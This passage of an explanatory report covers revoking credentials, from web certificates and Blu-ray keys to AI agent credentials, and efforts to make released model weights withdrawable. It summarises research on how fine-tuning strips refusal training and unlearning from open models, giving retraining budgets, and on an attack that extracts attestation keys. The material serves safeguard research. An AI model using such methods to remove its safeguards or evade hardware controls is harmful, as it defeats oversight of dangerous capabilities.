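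The calculation assumes that each new certificate has a new key. If the owner keeps the stolen key, the thief can copy the new certificate, which is public, and continue to impersonate the site. Zhang and colleagues found that up to 53% of replacement certificates reused the old key. If an owner keeps one key through eight 47-day certificates, the average exposure is 188 days, hardly shorter than before.

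A thief may also be able to prolong temporary access. APNIC describes an attacker who uses a stolen key to obtain a new certificate for the attacker's own key. The owner then has to discover that certificate and persuade its issuer to revoke it. Browsers can also resume an earlier secure session without examining the certificate again, and *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) found that they did not check whether the certificate had expired in the meantime. A malicious server could allow resumption for up to seven days and extend that period at every visit.

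APNIC's broader objection is that attackers finish their work in minutes or hours, so cutting certificate lifetimes from 90 days to 45 hardly affects them. This is persuasive when an attacker exploits a stolen key at once, but weaker when the attacker uses the key repeatedly or sells it. Heartbleed left many keys that could have been used this way, and some of the unrevoked certificates were due to remain valid until 2020.

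Short certificate lifetimes make sites depend on constant renewal. A site that renews when a third of the lifetime is left has about 133 days to repair a failed renewal of a 398-day certificate, and 16 days with a 47-day one. With a six-day certificate it would have two. An owner who shortens the period of exposure therefore shortens the time for repairs in the same proportion. Let's Encrypt began its own move from 90-day to 45-day certificates in May 2026. It recommends that sites monitor their certificates, according to de Wet's *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*.

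Renewal still puts less strain on an authority than a status check that fails closed. Adam Langley, a Google engineer quoted by APNIC, pointed out that if certificates lasted a few days, nobody would care about a six-hour outage, and only an outage lasting days would cause trouble.

### Revoking players that people already own

A browser can download a new revocation list, but a disc player may never go online after it is sold. AACS, the copy protection on Blu-ray discs, therefore delivers revocations on the discs themselves.

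Every player contains secret keys, and every disc carries a "media key block", which holds several encrypted copies of a key that the player needs to unlock the film. Each player can decrypt one of the copies unless it has been revoked. Cryptographers use the term "broadcast encryption" for the general problem of sending one message to a large audience while excluding chosen members.

Players can't all share one key, because revoking it would disable them all. Giving each player only its own key is also impractical, because the disc would need a separate entry for every player in the world.

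In 2001 Dalit Naor, Moni Naor and Jeffrey Lotspiech published the method that AACS adopted. It arranges the players as the leaves of a binary tree. Each group consists of all the players below one branching point, except those below some lower point. Each group has its own key, and a player can compute the keys of the groups it belongs to and no others.

Take eight players, numbered 1 to 8. To revoke player 3, the disc needs only one encrypted copy, for the group "everyone except 3". To revoke players 1 and 3, it needs three:

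- One for everyone except players 1 to 4, which serves players 5 to 8.
- One for players 1 and 2 except 1, which serves player 2.
- One for players 3 and 4 except 3, which serves player 4.

Revoking *r* players takes at most 2*r* − 1 encrypted copies, however many players exist. With a billion players and 10,000 revoked, the limit is 19,999 copies, or about 320 kB at 16 bytes each. Each player must store fewer than 500 secrets.

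The mathematics works well, but revocation protects only discs pressed afterward. The publisher cannot change the media key block on a disc it has already sold, so a revoked player can still decrypt the disc.

In 2007, after hackers extracted keys from software players, the organisation that licenses AACS replaced the keys, and honest users had to update their software to play new films. The old keys still unlocked the old discs. Hackers had reportedly obtained a key for the new discs about a week before they went on sale.

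Computers are a partial exception. A disc drive stores the newest list of revoked software it has read, so playing a new disc can stop revoked software from using that drive, even with old discs. This works only if the user inserts a new disc, and it doesn't affect copies of films that people have already made.

The licensing organisation also has to know which player to revoke. Hackers could hide the player's identity by publishing the key to an individual film and keeping the player's keys secret.

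### Credentials for AI systems

A provider of a hosted AI model can revoke access more easily than a certificate authority can. It both issues and checks the customer's key, so it doesn't have to inform billions of browsers. Refusing access when a key can't be checked also causes little extra disruption if the check runs alongside the model, because customers can't use the model anyway when the provider's servers are down. The web's difficulties arise again when many companies accept the same agent's credential, since each must learn of a revocation or query someone who knows.

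The response to Heartbleed is a strong argument for making those shared credentials expire unless somebody renews them. An operator may not notice that an agent's key has leaked, or may put off revoking it to avoid an interruption. But lifetimes suited to websites are far too long for agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls in a few minutes. The heartbeat credentials described earlier expire within seconds unless renewed. Firefox's experience suggests that the number of revocations need not be an obstacle, since a laptop can store the status of hundreds of millions of credentials.

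Both web methods depend on the browser's user and maker. The user is the potential victim and wants the browser to reject a stolen certificate, and the maker can send it an update. Someone who misuses downloaded model weights wants revocation to fail, and will not install a revocation list or software that enforces an expiry date.

Downloaded weights are more like an old disc, which still plays in a revoked player. The developer can refuse a customer its next model, much as AACS can stop a revoked player from playing new films, but the customer can keep running the model they already have. Losing access to new releases may matter more for AI, because an old model falls behind its successors while an old film plays as well as ever. But withholding newer models does not make the old one less dangerous. An expiry date would affect the customer's copy only if the customer could not bypass the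 mechanism enforcing it, which is the idea behind expiring licences built into AI chips.

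## Attempts to make released model weights withdrawable

Some developers want to publish a model's weights without losing all control over how people use them. They can keep a dangerous ability out of the published model, so that there is less to withdraw, or release the model in a form that runs only while somebody continues to permit it.

Leaving an ability out of a model gives less control than revocation, because the developer must decide before release what to omit. It may still be worthwhile. In the worked example of hosted and open release, a dangerous open model caused a loss of 50. If a safeguard cut this loss to below 36 without making the model less useful, open release would have a higher average value than hosted release.

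### Refusing, unlearning and never learning

Developers usually train a finished model to refuse harmful requests. The model keeps the knowledge needed to comply, so anyone who trains away the refusals gets the whole ability back. Unlearning is further training that makes a finished model perform badly on a dangerous subject. Data filtering instead removes the subject from the training material, so the model never learns it.

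Refusal training offers very little protection once the weights are public. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that testers had removed the safeguards on open models within minutes. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights. They scored each altered model's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1, and counted only alterations that preserved at least 90% of the model's original score on a general test. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering, including five versions of Llama 3 to which researchers had added special defences.

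These scores measure how readily a model complies. A model that complies but lacks knowledge of pathogens is much less useful to someone who wants to make a pathogen, so most research on durable safeguards now focuses on limiting models' dangerous knowledge.

### Self-destructing models

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) sets a modest goal for such a safeguard. An attacker who retrains the published model for a forbidden task should do no better than one who starts with an untrained model. The name is a little misleading, since nothing in the model erases itself.

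The training program repeatedly simulated an attacker retraining the model for the forbidden task. It then adjusted the original weights so that this retraining would work badly, while preserving the model's performance on a permitted task.

They tested the idea on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession, and the forbidden one was to identify their gender. The simulated attackers had up to 1,000 steps of retraining and 50 attempts to find good settings. However many examples the attackers had, starting from the blocked model worked about as well for the forbidden task as starting from an untrained one. A simpler method that did not simulate attackers had no apparent effect.

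Blocking cannot make a task hard to learn if an untrained model can learn it easily. When the biographies still contained "he" and "she", an untrained model learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. Henderson and colleagues had to replace the pronouns to give a trained model much of an advantage that blocking could remove. The method also requires the developer to name the harmful task in advance and collect data on it.

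### Tamper-resistant training on larger models

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied the same principle to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Their method, TAR, first suppresses dangerous knowledge and then trains the model against simulated attackers who try to restore it. They measured that knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions on weapons-related subjects, on which guessing would score 25%.

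TAR reduced the model's score on the biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 28.1%. Tamirisa and colleagues then retrained the model in 26 different ways, for 500 steps by default, and its average score rose to 35.2%. RMU, a standard unlearning method, reduced the score to 31.2%, but retraining raised it to an average of 64.9%. Retraining therefore restored an average of about 17% of the lost score under TAR and 86% under RMU. TAR also kept scores on chemical and cybersecurity questions close to chance, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

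An average is a poor measure of security because an attacker can make many attempts and keep the best result. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original biosecurity tests on a newer version of the TAR model, running each test five times with 1,000 steps of retraining per run. According to the original results, retraining had restored nothing in two of these tests and had raised the score to about 45% in the third. In the new runs, the best score in every test was above 60%, which means that retraining had restored more than three quarters of the suppressed score.

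Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in RepNoise, a defence for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 examples. But in some of the repeated tests, the worst run produced a model about as harmful as an undefended one.

The TAR model had also lost more general ability than its developers' tests had shown. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8% after treatment, and it often answered harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Some of its apparent ignorance about weapons was therefore due to general damage, which makes its low scores on weapons questions before retraining less impressive.

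Qi and colleagues want claims about AI model safeguards to be as specific as the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while independent testers found that the best withstand several hundred.

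Unlearning has a similar record. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that unlearning hides hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and reports that retraining on as few as ten examples has defeated leading methods. Users rarely learn how well a particular model would resist such retraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported deliberately retraining it for harm as a test before release.

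### Filtering the training data

If unlearning leaves recoverable knowledge in a model, a developer may do better to keep that knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

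Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the dangerous subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then retrained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted this retraining, withstanding over ten times as much as models protected by safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated text restored none of the missing knowledge, though it quickly defeated one of the added safeguards.

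O'Brien, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of retraining is not much. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that it cost about $200. They expect suitable data to be a greater obstacle than computing, since the documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce. But someone else might gather useful documents far more cheaply, and the paper does not establish how the effort spent on a dataset affects the result.

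Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that a user gives it. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given the abstract of the relevant paper. An added safeguard prevented this, but no model withstood an attack that combined several approaches.

This weakness could help a developer that keeps control of the documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that the provider of a filtered, hosted model could give trusted users a database of the missing knowledge. The developer of an open model could do something similar by publishing the filtered weights and keeping the database on its own server. The developer could then revoke access to it, but could not take back documents that users had already saved.

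Filtering works well for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training material. It has been much less successful against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. It would probably also be a poor way to prevent cyberattacks, because fixing a security flaw requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting it.

Developers of biology models already filter the training data for models they release. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, exclude viruses that infect organisms such as plants and animals. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, exclude many viral proteins. The paper calls it an open question whether results from language models will carry over to these systems.

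### Suppression throughout training

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual medical words and passages from the training data instead of whole documents, which preserved more useful material for the same reduction in medical ability. Their largest filtered models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were about as good at medical text as ordinary models trained with a 7,000th of the computing power (a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown").

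That figure describes how much the model failed to learn, but an attacker cares about how much retraining would restore the missing knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured this for models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They also tested a more active safeguard, in which they removed medical documents from the main training data and used some of them at regular intervals to push the model away from medical knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had instead tried teaching their models false facts about biological threats, which often raised the models' scores on the real questions.

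Each model was then retrained on medical papers until it could predict new medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. By this measure, every model fully regained the ability, but the models differed in how much retraining they needed.

| Safeguard | Tokens to restore the ability, 113 million parameters | Tokens to restore the ability, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
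| Removing medical words and passages | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning with RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Removing documents and suppressing the subject throughout training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the largest model, suppression throughout training took about 20 times as much retraining to undo as removing documents alone, and this advantage grew with each increase in model size. General performance hardly changed, though performance in biology, which overlaps with medicine, fell somewhat. Adding unlearning at the end made little difference at any size, which supports the view that a developer should act before the model has learned the subject.

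The protection is still weak in absolute terms. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20 billion tokens for the largest. An attacker needed only about a ten-thousandth of that amount to restore the model's ability to predict medical text.

A model's ability to predict text may be easier to restore than its ability to answer hard questions, because it can quickly learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers without learning the facts that a multiple-choice question requires. When Glarou and Jaggi continued retraining well beyond this point, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model that had only been filtered. The choice of measure may also explain part of the gap between their results and those of *Deep Ignorance*, whose filtered models resisted 305 million tokens of retraining.

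The results favour filtering and early suppression over safeguards added to a finished model. They don't show how much retraining a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would need, because a trend across four small models may not hold at that size.

### Encrypted weights in attested hardware

A developer that wants to respond to dangers it discovers later needs some continuing control over the copy. One proposal is to distribute only encrypted weights and to give the decryption key only to approved hardware. The process would work as follows:

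1. The developer publishes the encrypted file, which anybody may copy.
2. A customer's machine sends the developer's key server an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the hardware and the software it is running.
3. The server checks the statement and sends back the key in a form that only this machine can read.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory, which its owner cannot inspect, and runs the model there.
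5. When the session ends or the key expires, the machine deletes the key and has to ask for another.

The developer revokes access by refusing the next request for a key. This works however widely the encrypted file has spread, because every new session must get a key from the key server, just as every request in a system of forwarders must go through a forwarder.

Much of the technology needed to make model weights revocable already exists. Nvidia's H100 chip and its successors can process data in protected memory and produce attestations, and cloud companies rent out machines with this feature. Customers mainly use it to keep their data private from the cloud provider. Using it to make a widely distributed model revocable is still largely a proposal. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives a "Low" technological readiness rating,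 which it uses for ideas without a working prototype, to models that run only on specific hardware and to models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes.

Under this arrangement, customers can keep their data in their own building, which may matter greatly to a hospital. But they cannot examine the weights or alter them freely, and the developer can still end their access. The arrangement is closer to hosted access on the customer's premises than to an open release.

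It also gives the person it is meant to exclude physical possession of the hardware that holds the secret. In October 2025, researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, in which they extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors using equipment that cost under $1,000. With such keys, they could also defeat the attestation system for Nvidia's chips. The attack required physical access to the machine, which is hard to get in a guarded data centre but which a customer who owns the machine already has.

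A single leak of the decrypted weights would be enough to defeat withdrawal, because anyone with a copy could run the model without contacting the key server. Suppose 1,000 customers each run the model on their own premises, and each site independently has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the weights. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A developer could reduce the risk by supplying only a few well-guarded sites, but the more it restricts access this way, the less open the release is.

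### Chips that need a renewable licence

Another approach is to control the chips instead of the model file. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed this in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. A protected module in each AI chip would check that the chip had up-to-date software and, where the rules required it, a valid operating licence. If the check failed, the module would stop the chip from working.

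Suppose a company buys 1,000 chips with 90-day licences. The cycle would have four stages:

1. **Issue.** A licensing office checks the company and signs a licence for each chip. The licence names the chip's unique identifier, so the company cannot transfer it to another chip.
2. **Metering.** The module counts down the 90 days, or a fixed amount of computation if the licence sets one. It stores the count where the owner cannot reset it, because otherwise an old licence would last for ever.
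3. **Expiry.** Before the allowance runs out, the company applies for renewal. The office checks whether anything has changed, such as evidence that somebody has smuggled the chips abroad.
4. **Refusal.** If the office does not renew the licence, the chip stops or slows down when the allowance is used up.

The chip stops unless a new licence arrives, so the licensing office never has to send it a command, and a smuggler gains nothing by disconnecting it from the internet. The heartbeat credentials for AI agents work on the same principle, and choosing how long each licence lasts involves the same trade-off.

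Some of the parts are already in use. Many chips run only software signed by the manufacturer, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. In a 2024 paper on "offline licensing", James Petrie argued that a software update could add a basic version of the cycle to chips with common security features, which public documents suggested the H100 had. He estimated that this might take less than a year, but warned that the basic version would be vulnerable to physical attacks on the chip.

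The complete scheme remains a proposal. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated the use of special chip hardware to monitor or restrict AI "Low" in readiness. They rated restrictions on a whole data centre, including kill switches for its chips, "High", but these require the authorities to know about the data centre and have power over it.

Licensing is more robust than encrypted weights in one respect. Someone who defeats the module in one chip can use only that chip without a license, and must repeat the work on thousands more to run a large operation, whereas a single leak of decrypted weights lets anyone who gets a copy run the model.

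However, a chip licence controls computing power and doesn't distinguish between models. If a company uses its 1,000 chips to run both a dangerous model and a hospital's records system, refusing to renew the licences stops both. The office could refuse only if it had evidence of what the company was running, which a meter that counts operations doesn't provide. Withdrawing one particular model would require chips that identify the models they run, or that run only approved ones. Either would be much more intrusive, and a user might still evade identification by altering the weights.

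### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia rejected such controls in an August 2025 post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent vulnerability that criminals and hostile states could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. It gave the authorities a way to read users' messages, and researchers found flaws in it. Reber accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them.

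The concern about trust was not hypothetical. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

Advocates of chip controls reply that they are not proposing secret access, since a manufacturer could publish the design of a licensing module for outside experts to examine. Offline licensing also avoids the remote "off" command that makes a conventional kill switch dangerous. Someone who stole the key that signs licences could use it to license smuggled chips but not to shut down anyone else's. If someone disabled the licensing office, chips would stop only as their licences ran out. If companies renewed their 90-day licences a month early, the office would have at least a month to recover before their chips stopped.

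This largely answers the fear that hackers could cause a sudden, worldwide shutdown, but Reber's underlying objection remains. The module would add code that attackers could study, and a flaw in a chip's hardware may be impossible to repair after sale. Buyers would also have to trust whoever runs the licensing office. Whether these risks are acceptable depends on how often licensing would stop serious misuse, and nobody has operated such a scheme for long enough to know.

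### The US Chip Security Act

The US bill closest to becoming law deals with a simpler matter, the location of chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to prevent the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would require the Commerce Department to set up location checks and manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion. The department would also study further safeguards.

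Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text would let the department choose among several kinds of check, including periodic inspections and signals from the chip. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that owners who can predict an inspection can hide smuggled chips beforehand. The criticism is reasonable, but random inspections would be an easy remedy.

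In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

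On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include the bill in the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. He was the last lawmaker who had to approve its inclusion, and getting his agreement may have been the bill's hardest political obstacle. Congress must still pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

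The location checks alone would not switch off a chip or stop it from running a particular model. They could give a licensing office the evidence of smuggling it would need before refusing to renew a chip's licence, but the bill's location requirement does not create such an office.

### Chips already sold and weights already decrypted

A licensing module protects only the chips that contain it. A manufacturer might be able to add a basic version to older chips through an update, as Petrie suggested, but an owner who wants to avoid control would not install it. The manufacturer could then withhold later updates and technical support, which would inconvenience the owner but would not stop the chip from working.

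The share of chips outside the scheme could shrink quickly. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's computing power for AI would grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip had a licensing module, older chips would then provide at most a tenth of the total. This would substantially constrain anyone training a new model at the largest scale.

A chip licensing scheme would do much less to withdraw a model that is already public, because the computing power needed to run that model does not grow. Chips that can run it today will still be able to run it when they make up only a tenth of the world's supply. Users can also compress a model to fit smaller machines. Henderson and colleagues noted that an open-source project had run Llama models with billions of parameters on a MacBook Pro. Licensing every computer of that kind would affect hundreds of millions of people who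 have nothing to do with dangerous AI.

Weights that have leaked in decrypted form are an ordinary file, so refusing to issue another key has no effect on them. Chip licences could still stop someone from running the file if all the suitable hardware they could get required a licence. Neither scheme can stop someone who has the decrypted file and a few chips that don't need a licence, and that person can give the file to anyone else with similar chips.

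## What happened to copies of withdrawn models and datasets

Encrypted weights and chip licences are still largely proposals, but publishers have withdrawn ordinary downloads of models and datasets several times since 2019. In each case below, someone later looked for surviving copies or came across them.

| Withdrawn item | Official availability | Reason given | What people could still get afterwards |
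|---|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC, videos of people on a university campus | 2016 to 2019 | None officially; a creator later admitted breaching ethics rules | Two datasets derived from it |
| MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of faces | 2016 to 2019 | "The research challenge is over" | The original, five derived datasets, 20 repositories of trained models |
| LLaMA, Meta's language model | To approved researchers only, for a week before it leaked in 2023 | Unauthorised distribution | The full model |
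| LAION-5B, an index of online images | March 2022 to December 2023 | Links to suspected child sexual abuse images | Models trained on it and, eight months later, a cleaned version |
| WizardLM-2, a Microsoft language model | A few hours in April 2024 | A missed toxicity test | Copies of the smaller version, at least until February 2025 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Runway's image generator | October 2022 to August 2024 | "Planned deprecation" | An identical copy, at least until July 2026 |

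### Models that reappeared

On 24 February 2023, Meta began offering LLaMA only to researchers who requested access and accepted a noncommercial licence. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted the whole package on the forum 4chan a week later. The post used BitTorrent, in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central host that Meta could ask to delete it. According to VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak and defended its practice of sharing models with researchers.

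On 20 March, Meta then sent GitHub a copyright notice about one repository, llama-dl, and alleged that all or most of its forks (copies that other users keep under their own accounts) infringed too. Because the network contained more than 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 of them. The notice did not affect the torrent. In June, two US senators complained to Meta that the full model had appeared online within days and was available anywhere in the world without oversight (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

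The notice relied on Meta's ownership of the model and did not mention danger. A developer that used the same procedure against a dangerous model would also have to claim a property right in it, and the law on whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled.

WizardLM-2 is a clearer test of how much a fast withdrawal helps, because its publishers reversed their decision within hours. A team at Microsoft Research Asia had released two versions online under the Apache 2.0 licence. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a report quoted on Slashdot, and the team had skipped the toxicity test, which checks whether a model will produce abusive or otherwise harmful text. On its Hugging Face page, the WizardLM team apologised, said it was unfamiliar with the new release process, and promised to publish the model again after testing.

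Several people had already downloaded Microsoft's WizardLM-2 and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported. The hosting company OctoAI was offering the larger version to its customers under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". After Microsoft withdrew the model, OctoAI ran the kind of safety test Microsoft had missed and published *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

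Other copies surfaced later on Hugging Face. The user amazingvince had a repository called *Not-WizardLM-2-7B*, apparently the smaller model renamed. Another user, lucyknada, uploaded *microsoft_WizardLM-2-7B* about seven months after Microsoft had deleted the original, so a search for public copies in the months between could not have found it.

Withdrawing a model within a few hours can still be too late. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who downloads it independently has a 1% chance of uploading it again. After 500 downloads, the chance of at least one new upload would be 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99%. To have an even chance of avoiding any new uploads, the publisher would have to withdraw the model by about the 69th download. The true rate probably rises when a withdrawal makes the news.

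WizardLM-2 is weaker evidence about what would happen to copies of a dangerous model. Microsoft withdrew it over a missed test rather than a failed one, and the Apache licence allowed anyone to share copies. If Microsoft had announced that the model helped users make weapons, some of the people who uploaded it might have hesitated, and the hosting sites might have removed it.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for much longer. Stability AI, which had donated computing power for its training, made the first takedown request when the model was released in October 2022, telling Hugging Face that the upload was a leak of its intellectual property. Runway denied any breach, and Stability AI withdrew the request. The Hugging Face employee julien-c opened a public thread about the dispute, *Legal issue(s)*, where one commenter joked about downloading the model while reading the arguments.

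In August 2024 Runway deleted the model itself. Stanford researchers had called it the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still accessible. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The timing suggests Harris's question was at least part of the cause.

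By 7 September, nine days after Runway removed the original page, a volunteer account on Hugging Face had a replacement. In November 2025, Hugging Face's counter for the replacement page showed 2.36 million downloads. When the user aki0327 complained in July 2025 that the original page had disappeared, someone on the forum replied with the replacement's address.

In 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the image-model site Civitai banned modified models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. The ban applied only to Civitai's own site, where it worked. Users moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

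In May 2026 the Heretic project, a small free-software group, took down its derivatives of Llama after a legal notice from a representative of Meta. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* notes that the specific legal claims were not fully public. Heretic could remove the files only from repositories it controlled. It also opened a mirror in Germany and began working to keep its other models available without relying on any single host, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. These steps may make future notices to Heretic less effective.

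### Retracted datasets

Datasets leave better evidence than models do, because researchers publish papers that name the data they used. DukeMTMC contained footage of thousands of students, and researchers in the United States, China, Australia, Britain and elsewhere downloaded it to test software that recognises the same pedestrian on different cameras. Chinese researchers accounted for 143 of the verified citations, nearly half the total, according to the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). The creators of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M took both datasets down in 2019, after Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace investigated them and criticised how the images had been collected and how others were using them.

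Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), measured how two datasets were used after they were retracted. They listed the known derivatives of each dataset, including models trained on it, and used the search engine Semantic Scholar to find papers that cited the dataset or a derivative. This gave about 1,400 papers for each dataset. Peng read a 20% sample and recorded whether each paper had used the data. The full analysis covered 946 papers, including papers on a third face dataset that had not been retracted.

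In the sample, papers published in 2020 used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. If the sample is representative, the full set of papers it was drawn from contains roughly 370 and 275 uses. These are lower bounds, since the search missed derivatives that were not on the original list. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same team counted at least 135 papers published after June 2019 that used DukeMTMC data.

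Some of this use reflects publication delay, because a paper published in early 2020 may report experiments from before the retraction. There is also no estimate of how often researchers would have used the datasets without the retraction. The counts show that researchers kept using the datasets after the retraction, though possibly much less than they otherwise would have.

The MS-Celeb-1M images were still on Academic Torrents and Archive.org. Peng and his colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, yet researchers used DukeMTMC more than MS-Celeb-1M in 2020, mostly through derivatives. The most popular derivative was DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped pedestrian images that a program can produce automatically from the original.

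The creators had also told users very little. Microsoft gave its explanation only in reply to a journalist, and a creator of DukeMTMC apologised outside official channels. When Microsoft's site for MS-Celeb-1M went down, the licence prohibiting redistribution disappeared too, so anyone who found a copy afterwards could no longer look up that rule.

*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that there is no standard process for withdrawing a dataset, and that in a study of six prominent retractions, the creators gave no reason for three. It recommends posting a clear notice where people used to find the data. The site Papers with Code did this for Tiny Images, a dataset its creators withdrew after criticism of its offensive labels and its use of people's images without consent. A notice won't stop someone determined to misuse the data, but most users of these datasets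 were academics whose papers had to pass peer review, and a reviewer who has seen the notice can object.

*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. The apparent decline is hopeful, but the two teams searched differently, and some of it is probably due to the later team's weaker search. That team's first search, on GitHub itself, found no machine-learning system that used any of the withdrawn datasets, and it found the four projects only through Google.

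Complete removal would have a drawback too. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, whom Peng and colleagues quote, warn that researchers need to be able to study a dataset that has shaped systems in everyday use. Destroying every copy would remove the evidence of what those systems had learned from.

### Withdrawn material inside training data

A withdrawal notice helps only if it stays with the copy, and in AI training data it often doesn't. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used for training language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. It found about 12,200 of them, or about one in three. In a checked sample of the retracted papers in the collection, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in it. OpenAlex, a public index of research, correctly marked 392 of 397 retracted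 papers in a separate sample. The retraction information was easy to get, but the people who compiled the training data had not included it.

The withdrawal of LAION-5B went better. LAION, a German nonprofit, had published this index of web links and captions, and developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some links led to sexual images of children. LAION took the index down at once. Eight months later, after working with Stanford and anti-abuse organisations in Canada and Britain, it published a version with more than 2,000 suspect links removed.

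Honest developers who need an index like LAION's now have a good reason to stop using the old one. Microsoft and Duke offered no comparable replacement for their datasets. A publisher can't force anyone to delete a copy, but it can offer a more attractive replacement, which may be the most effective step it can take with users who mean no harm. Nobody seems to have measured how many of LAION's users switched.

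The new index did not change any model trained on the old one. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised LAION's work and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" still capable of producing such images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on its official page for eight months after its training data was taken down.

### Family trees of derivatives

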